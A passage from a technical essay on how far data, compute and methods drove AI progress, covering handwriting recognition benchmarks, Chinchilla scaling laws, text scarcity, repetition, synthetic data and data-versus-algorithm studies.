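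A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several such networks.

### Does distortion count as data, compute or method?

Adding distorted digits to a training set has much the same effect as adding new data. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 distorted digits to the 60,000 real ones but kept the total number of images shown during training the same. The error rate of LeNet-5 fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Extra computing power cannot explain that gain, but the gain is not much larger than the uncertainty in each figure, which is about 0.1 percentage points.

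But nobody had collected any new digits. The information came from people who knew which changes leave a digit recognisable. Cireşan's team, for example, rotated ones and sevens less than other digits because the two look similar. The Bell Laboratories researchers acknowledged that distortion built some of their knowledge of characters into the training. Distortion is therefore a method, and it needs computing power to be worthwhile. On an ordinary processor, distorting all of MNIST took only 93 seconds per pass, or about 36 hours for 1,400 passes, but learning from the distorted digits would have taken months.

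Distortion is therefore best seen as a way to replace some kinds of data with computing power, much as paraphrasing can stretch a limited supply of text. It cannot supply everything that new examples would. For example, slanting and warping a seven without a crossbar will not add one. LeCun and colleagues noted that people could easily read several of the digits LeNet-5 still misclassified, which were written in styles with few training examples. They expected more real data to help with those.

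### From digits to manuscripts

A competition run by NIST had already shown how much the choice of writers matters. Entrants trained their systems on digits written by census workers, and many reached error rates below 1% on other digits from the same source. They did much worse on the official test, which used digits written by high school students. MNIST mixes the two groups, so it is an easier test than one using digits from a new group of writers.

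Historical documents are even harder because a reader has to find the lines, follow them in the right order and separate joined letters, and each period and region had its own scripts. The historian Dan Cohen wrote in his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, that software for printed books quickly approached 99% accuracy, while the best systems for handwriting struggled to reach 80%.

Transcribed examples are also scarce, because few people can read the old scripts. El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues (2026), in *ATHAAR*, cite an estimate of more than three million volumes of Arabic manuscripts. They list six earlier collections of transcriptions. The largest has about 36,000 lines, and one has only 640. Their own collection, of medieval works on astronomy and mathematics, has 3,893 lines.

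The usual solution was to train a separate model for each kind of handwriting. According to the historian Mark Humphries, a standard model on the platform Transkribus gets about 8% of characters wrong in English documents, and users can reduce this to about 3% by supplying dozens of transcribed pages. Transkribus reports 11.5% for its general model on its own English test.

The accuracy that handwriting recognition needs depends on how the text will be used. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) measured how errors affect four kinds of research on Greek papyri, and found that one still works with 20% of characters wrong, while another needs no more than 3% wrong.

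### General models on historical handwriting

Multimodal models learn from large collections of text and images, and can transcribe a page without being trained on that handwriting. In early 2025, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza's *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* found that commercial multimodal models were best on modern handwriting, but that neither they nor Transkribus were consistently better on historical documents. That September, *CHURRO* described a small open model, trained on historical pages, that beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on old handwriting by 6.5 points on a measure of similarity to the correct text.

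Gemini 3 Pro, released two months later, was much better at reading English handwriting. Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested it on 50 documents from the 18th and 19th centuries (Humphries, 2025, *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*). It got 1.67% of characters and 4.4% of words wrong. Excluding errors in punctuation and capitalization, and cases where the original was ambiguous, the character error rate was 0.69%. Experienced typists in an older study got 0.95% of characters wrong when copying typewritten text, which is easier to read. Eighteen months earlier, Gemini 1.5 had got about one word in five wrong.

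The result does not extend to all handwriting. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on documents in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest average character error rate on handwriting, 28.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 31.2%, but error rates varied greatly around these averages.

| Handwriting | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern French letters | 3.9% | 2.7% |
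| Modern English | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Medieval Latin prayer books | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% |

Most of these rows are based on about ten images. On whole pages, a model also gets a high error rate if it reads the right words in the wrong order, so some of the worst figures may be due to page layout as much as to handwriting.

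El Jamiy and colleagues avoided that problem by giving the models one line at a time. Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model, got 16 to 22% of characters wrong in the Arabic manuscripts, while two expert transcribers differed from each other by 2.6%. Showing the model three transcribed lines first lowered its error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. CHURRO got at least 59% wrong, perhaps partly because its developers built it to read whole pages. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

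### How other text makes up for missing transcriptions

Reading an old document takes knowledge of how people formed their letters and what they were likely to write. Only the knowledge of letter shapes requires pictures of handwriting. IBM's early speech recognisers divided the problem the same way.

Knowledge of language substantially improved the transcription of medieval English court records in one experiment. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that a network trained for the project on transcribed records got 21% of words wrong. A simple language model based on pairs of words lowered this to 18%. When Gemini 3 Pro corrected the transcripts, the rate fell to 12%. No existing model could produce a useful transcript of these records by itself, so the transcribed examples were still needed.

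Correction of this kind seems to work best when the system that produces the transcript is much weaker than the one that corrects it. Humphries reported in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* that the newest general models tend to introduce as many errors as they fix when they correct each other's transcripts.

Knowledge of language also causes errors. In Humphries' test, 61% of Gemini's errors replaced the text on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in DeepSeek-OCR, which read the scrambled word "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambling of "repeated", as "expected". The model failed completely on random text. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Greek and Arabic editions. The output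 of all five multimodal models they tested differed more from the displayed text than that of two traditional text-recognition systems. Such mistakes are hard to spot because the result still reads well.

Context helps least with numbers, because the rest of the sentence may not show whether the writer put 1765 or 1766. Names and numbers made up 6% of Gemini's errors. A system that reads isolated digits, as in 1989, gets no help from language and must learn everything from images.

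Humphries sees Gemini's progress as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson. That fits the English results, but Google has not disclosed how much computing power, text or transcribed handwriting went into each version, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects. More computing at run time did not help, since Humphries got the best transcripts with the model's reasoning set to the minimum.

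For less common material, training on transcriptions of similar pages can still matter more than model size. In tests by Boillet and colleagues, CHURRO, which has only 3 billion parameters, got 21% of characters wrong on Romanian pages and 30% on Turkish ones, compared with 41% and 64% for Gemini 3 Pro. CHURRO's training data came from the same collection as those test pages.

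## How far computing power can replace missing text

Speech and handwriting recognisers get knowledge of language from written text, because it is much more plentiful than transcripts. Language models are already trained on text, so they have no similar larger source to draw on. If developers run out of new text while computing power keeps growing, further progress will depend on how much of the missing text that power can replace.

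### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022, most developers spent extra computing power on larger models and trained them all on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked whether this was a good way to spend it. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

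$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. The formula assumes that the model sees each token once.

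The team then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The formula is now called the Chinchilla law.

The published constants in the Chinchilla formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent had made the fit worse. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Hoffmann's team had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a later check, also found a ratio of about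 20 under three ways of counting the parameters.

With the corrected constants, the law splits the loss of the two models as follows.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, with floor of 1.817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Data was the main limit on Gopher. Doubling its training text would have lowered the loss by 0.030, while doubling the size of the model would have lowered it by 0.011. For Chinchilla, the two gains are almost equal, at about 0.017 each.

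### What an infinitely large model saves

The law also gives an upper limit on how much text a larger model can replace. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with fixed compute, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less text. At the best split this exchange no longer changes the loss, which means that

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now let the model grow without limit, so that the loss from limited size disappears. The developer can then cut the text from *D* to a smaller amount *D′*, until the loss from limited text has grown by as much as the other term has shrunk:

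$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)$$

Solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio is about 8.5 with the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and with their unrounded values. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give 7.1, and changing either by one standard error gives ratios between 6.6 and 7.8. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds the figure to 10 and uses it to argue that larger models alone will never learn from as little language as people do.

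The saving is so small because limited model size causes only about half of the avoidable loss at the best split between model size and text. Removing that half lets the loss from limited text double without raising the total. Under the corrected law, the loss from limited text doubles when the text is cut to between a sixth and a seventh of its original amount.

Most of the saving is also unaffordable. The table uses the corrected constants and starts from a compute-optimal model.

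| Text divided by | Parameters multiplied by | Training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 450 | 75 |
| 7 | 240,000 | 35,000 |

Halving the text is cheap, and dividing it by four is possible for a rich company. Dividing it by seven is out of reach.

The law is least reliable for very large models trained on little text, however. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with hundreds of training runs at Meta and elsewhere. It was accurate when size and text were in balance, but missed by up to several percent when one was far larger than the other. An error of that size is bigger than the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

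$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

Growing the model then helps more when there is also more text. The typical error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% for three runs larger than any used in the fit, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a second collection of runs.

The formula for the saving is the same under this law, because two models have equal loss when the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever the power *k* is. But α and β take different values when fitted with *k*, so the saving may not be 7 or 8.5.

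### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once. The paper projected that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Training a compute-optimal model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, a scale the paper projected developers would reach in 2028.

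In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the supply about fivefold because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and by another factor of two to five because models can train on the same text several times. The supply of usable text therefore depends on filtering and training methods, and better filtering could increase it again.

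The forecast period has begun, but there is still no firm evidence of whether the text has run out. In October, 姚 (2026) repeated the range of 2026 to 2032 in *大模型竞争进入下半场* and wrote that good public text was gradually running out. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, mentions the same dates. These reports repeat the 2024 estimate without independently confirming it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The upper end would be most of the estimated stock, but companies rarely publish their totals, which can also include repeated text and text written by models.

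It is clearer that a shortage of text will limit progress than when it will. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows 3% a year, while training compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and text should increase in about equal proportion, so four times the compute requires twice the text. The shortfall then nearly doubles every year, and even an infinitely large model would save only enough text to offset about three years of that growth. Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar result. They calculated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off.

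Some languages have much less text on the web than English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English and 5% for Japanese. Much Chinese writing and video is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with outside developers. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

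More compute can replace some text in any language, and models also learn from other languages, so Stan's claim that "there is no hardware workaround" for this shortage is too strong. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that researchers at the Russian university ITMO estimated the Russian-language internet to be 10 to 20 times smaller than the world's. But they thought a general multilingual model needs only 5 to 30% Russian text. Foreign text helps less with local facts or with professional material, which they said was especially scarce in Russian.

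### When repetition starts to hurt

The simplest way to use more compute when text is limited is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeating text for up to four passes works nearly as well as using new text, but further passes help less and less.

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues described this by replacing the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number:

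$$\hat D = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant that sets how slowly repetition loses its value. If *R*\* were 15, four passes would be worth as much as 3.7 *U* tokens of fresh text, 16 passes would be worth as much as 10.5 *U*, and any number of passes would be worth less than 16 *U*.

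By this formula another pass can become useless but never harmful. Real models do get worse, because they overfit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes and added a penalty for repetition. The simplest version of their law, published in May 2026, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

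The model still learns something from each repeated pass, so the third term keeps shrinking. But each pass also adds to the penalty, which is larger for big models and small collections of text. Eventually the penalty grows faster than the third term shrinks, and further passes make the model worse. In a more detailed version that fits better, each pass does more damage than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the new law against two others by training the model size each gave as best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. They compared the models by perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens treated as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, which produced a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, which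 produced 19.3. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which produced 17.7. A developer who is short of text should therefore usually put extra compute into a larger model before adding many more passes.

The size of the penalty depends on the method. Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, reduced *P* by about 70% at ten times the usual strength. The table shows the perplexity of models trained on 250 million distinct tokens, with each model's size and number of passes chosen using the law.

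| Training compute | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 23.4 (350 million parameters, 6 passes) | 22.9 (350 million, 6 passes) |
| 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 22.9 (700 million, 5 passes) | 21.7 (550 million, 6 passes) |
| 1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 passes) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 passes) |

With the usual weight decay, more than three times the compute lowered perplexity by only 1%, so text was close to a strict bottleneck. With strong weight decay, the same increase lowered it by 11%. But strong weight decay raises the loss when the model sees all its text only once.

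### 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues tested the extreme case a year earlier, with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Much stronger weight decay stopped their larger models from overfitting, and ensembling (averaging the predictions of several separately trained models) lowered the loss further. Ensembling helps because each model happens to learn different patterns, so together they cover more of what the text contains.

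| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent gain in text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last three losses are extrapolations. The best system the team actually trained was an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which improved results as much as having 3.75 times the text would have. One such model alone was equivalent to having 2.09 times the text. These figures can't simply be multiplied by the 7 to 8.5 from the Chinchilla law, because the standard recipe here already used larger models and more passes over the text than a compute-optimal run would.

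The gain takes an enormous amount of compute. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens would use a model with about 10 million parameters and take about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. If each of the five models makes 16 passes, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, training them takes

$$5 \times 6 \times 1.4 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{8} \times 16 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

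or about 11,000 times as much. That is affordable for a small collection, such as the writing in a minority language or a company's private documents. Nobody could spend 11,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the whole public web. At that scale, developers can use strong weight decay and a few extra passes, but only a small part of what ensembling offers.

Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same savings for larger collections. The stock of public text is more than 100,000 times larger than the largest collection they tested, so applying the prediction to all of it is a long extrapolation.

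In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, they took a finished model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier study, and better settings might have improved its score too. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the same 4 billion tokens were enough to raise a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

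### Coupled laws, masking and diffusion models

Hiding part of the text can also reduce overfitting. A diffusion language model fills in randomly hidden tokens in any order, whereas an ordinary one predicts tokens from left to right. Different tokens are hidden on each pass through the text, so the diffusion model never sees quite the same example twice. Distorting handwritten digits differently before each pass works similarly. Two groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text was limited.

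In June 2026, Xu and colleagues traced most of this advantage to weak regularisation (techniques, such as weight decay, that limit overfitting). They trained both kinds of model, with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens.

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's lead over the ordinary model disappeared. The ordinary model's final loss was 0.06 lower, but researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss, so this difference does not show that the ordinary model is better. The two kinds of model also performed about equally at two other sizes.

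Adding masking to an ordinary model that already had strong weight decay still helped a little, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The gain was larger for bigger models, with the loss falling by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The largest model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%. On most other tests the difference was small.

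The same study produced the coupled law with an adjustable bottleneck, which fits training on a fixed amount of text better than the additive Chinchilla law does. The coupled law also fitted the results of Kim's team, with a typical error of 0.008 compared with 0.040 for the additive law, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the study's own runs. Videau's team found the same kind of interaction between model size and the amount of text in models trained on up to 512 billion tokens, so it is not limited to tiny collections. The law of Lovelace and colleagues represents the interaction by adding a penalty that depends on both model size and the amount of text. Xu's team avoided most of the harm that this penalty describes by choosing the best number of passes for every model.

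In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid or replaced tokens, had the model predict text from right to left or fill in a missing middle, and had it predict tokens beyond the next one. These changes let models train productively on the same text for hundreds of passes, and combining different kinds lowered the loss further.

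### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. This text contains no facts about the world beyond what the model has already learned, so it is not obvious why training on it should help. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it write more text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model performed better than the first and about matched their estimate for an infinitely large single model. They suggest that the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns from the real text, much as an ensemble would.

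Generated text can also reduce the computing power needed to run a large system. The team used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained one small model on both the generated and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the computing power to run.

When each new model trains on the output of the last, errors build up and the text drifts away from what people write, a problem known as model collapse. 姚 warns that generated text is now spreading across the web, where developers collect it unintentionally. Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the real text in the mixture. However, their experiment covered only one generation, and they knew which text was real, while developers who collect text from the web often do not.

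In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought that generated text had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Paraphrasing existing text has since helped too, though only in small models. It can also save less text than it seems to. When a large commercial model writes the paraphrases, some of the gain comes from the trillions of tokens that model was trained on rather than from computing. The experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because the teacher had seen only the same 200 million tokens.

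A program can use a small amount of expert work to label many examples. 姚 describes a system that the data company Snorkel AI built with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to find patients with a certain type of breast cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and software used the rules to label the records. The developers improved the rules by checking them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model was 93% accurate. 姚 gives no figure for a model trained entirely on hand-labelled records, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the developers lost by using rules to label the records.

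### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

Reinforcement learning turns computing power into training data more directly. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation. The checks add new information about which attempts were right. This works best where checking is easy and reliable, such as when a computer can run a program against tests or compare an answer with a known solution.

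According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the compute for next-token training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Leading companies then shifted towards improving models trained this way with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

One limit of reinforcement learning is that the model must already succeed sometimes. If it solves a task once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If it solves the task once in a million attempts, the developer needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of a success. A model that has learned nothing about a subject from text may never produce a correct answer to learn from, so reinforcement learning can't entirely replace ordinary training data.

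The feedback is also sparse. In ordinary training, the model gets a correction at every token, but a verdict of right or wrong gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. If the model fails 99 times out of 100, the verdicts give an average of only 0.08 bits per attempt. According to the essay, a common method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

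Someone must also supply the tasks and ways to check the answers. The essay argues that every skill takes hundreds of experts, who write example solutions and marking guides for work such as formatting documents or preparing securities filings. Its evidence is mostly job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that data companies earn. This evidence shows that AI companies want a lot of expert work, but not how much they need. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning has moved part of the data shortage from web text to expert knowledge. Developers can buy more expert knowledge, unlike old web pages, but its price does not fall as quickly as the price of computing.

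### The 2026 shortage of compute for users

In 2026 AI companies also complained of a shortage of computing power, which might seem to contradict the idea that text is the scarce input. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had scaled back its video generator Sora to free computing power for its main services. Users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, and the price of renting Nvidia's chips had risen by about 48% in recent months. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia attributed much of the demand to AI agents, which call a model many times for a single task.

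This was mainly a shortage of run-time compute. Companies could have sold more answers with more chips, but that does not show that training the next model on more chips, with the same text, would have improved it much. A company can be short of both chips to serve its customers and text to train its models.

Training models and serving customers compete for the same chips. According to Parkiet's *Siedem firm technologicznych zainwestuje 9 bln USD w infrastrukturę AI*, the broker Meritz Securities estimated that OpenAI gave up at least $1.21 billion in revenue by using processors for about ten weeks to train GPT-6 Astra instead of serving customers. A company that uses thousands of times more compute so that it needs less text therefore loses sales, in addition to paying for chips and electricity.

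The shortage of run-time compute also increases the demand for text, because it favours small models trained on more of it. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model half the compute-optimal size needs 2.5 times as much text to reach the same loss, and one a quarter of the size needs 18 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues noted that Meta had trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ten times the law's compute-optimal amount of text per parameter. They estimated that if developers generally used five times that optimal amount, they would be training on the whole stock of public text by 2027.

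## How much of the progress in language models came from methods and how much from data

A developer can pay people to gather and clean more text or to find better ways of learning from the text it already has. Language researchers argued about this choice long before today's models, when a million words was a normal training set.

### Two early arguments for data

Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers who wanted a better grammar checker, tested how well existing methods would work with much more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). They had four learning programs choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". No one had to label the answers by hand, because the writers of well-edited text had already picked the correct word. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used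 for this problem. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in text, up to the full billion words.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill reported that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. A very simple program that looked only at the word before and the word after beat every other program trained on 1 million words when it was trained on 10 million. They concluded that researchers should put more effort into building larger collections of text and less into comparing methods on small ones.

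The experiment compared the gain from extra text with the differences between programs that existed in 2001, which is a weak test of how much methods can matter. Even so, its results show that method mattered, since the simplest program was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. In a sample of the errors one program made after a billion words, 57% involved rare contexts that more text might cover. Another 42% came from sentences in which the nearby words do not determine the answer, so more text of the same kind would not help.

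For most tasks, text also doesn't come with the correct answers already in it. Banko and Brill calculated that paying people to check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would cost about $15 million. Letting programs label text themselves helped much less than adding correct labels. A program trained on a million correctly labelled words chose between "among" and "between" with 81.8% accuracy. Adding text labelled by a group of programs raised this to 83.4% at best, while a billion correctly labelled words raised it to 90.2%. A later reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were too few to estimate reliably how frequent some words are.

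In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a broader claim in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge. He compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six well-known results.

| Result | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-level" speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
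| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies photographs | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets under three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the data had been the limit.

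Part of the gap comes from how the essay dates algorithms and datasets. The winning programs used later variants of older algorithms, but the essay dates each algorithm from the first publication of an ancestor. It dates each dataset from the version used. If a field replaces its standard dataset every five years and everyone uses the newest one, the data behind a typical result will be two and a half years old, whether or not data was the limit. The essay also leaves out computing power, which grew enormously in chess.

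The first row is also wrong. In Lippmann's comparison three years later, the best machine still made about eleven times as many errors as people did on telephone conversations. Telephone speech is a counterexample, because neural networks cut errors by a third in 2011 using recordings from the early 1990s.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Recent studies measure improvements in compute. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10<sup>18</sup>, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function *f*(*C*) of the old recipe's compute budget *C*, where the new recipe gives the same performance with a budget of *C*/*f*(*C*). The gain can therefore differ between small and large budgets. If the old recipe cannot reach the score with any budget, the gain is undefined.

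Analysts can sometimes use published results to estimate how much training compute an improvement is worth. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses cases where a smaller model with the improvement outperforms a larger model without it. If the larger model took ten times as much compute to train, the improvement is worth at least a tenfold increase in training compute.

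This definition doesn't identify the cause of the saving. A developer who needs only a third of the compute has a gain of 3, whether the saving came from cleaner text or a better training procedure. Many people call the total "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho, who led the best-known study of it, wrote in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that the name is probably a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* now explicitly counts data quality along with algorithms and training techniques.

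Training a small model on the output of a larger one can make the gain look even bigger. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a gain came from data or method. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher of 2021 matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The reader thought DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and only an experiment that varies the text and the method separately could decide between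 them.

### Old recipes on new text, and new recipes on old text

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public collection of text and one publicly documented training recipe, which includes the model's design, the training procedure and its settings. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP each.

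The recipes range from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. A recent one, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web, and its developers trained a program to pick out the pages likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because comparing their loss on one text would have favoured whichever training collection resembled it most. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

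They put the overall gain at 1.57 times a year. This figure comes from the measured gain of changing both together, about 15 times over six years, rather than from multiplying those two factors.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both, as measured | About 15 | 1.57 |

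This can be consistent with their finding that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because that finding concerns test scores, where adding a contribution from the data and one from the recipe explains 88% of the variation. Points on a test convert into a fixed multiple of compute only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Small models often score close to chance at first and then improve faster. If that happened here, the second set of points would have required less compute than the first, and the joint gain would be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

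Patel and Han describe their result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from recipes. Counted in doublings of compute, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, so data accounted for about two thirds of the combined total.

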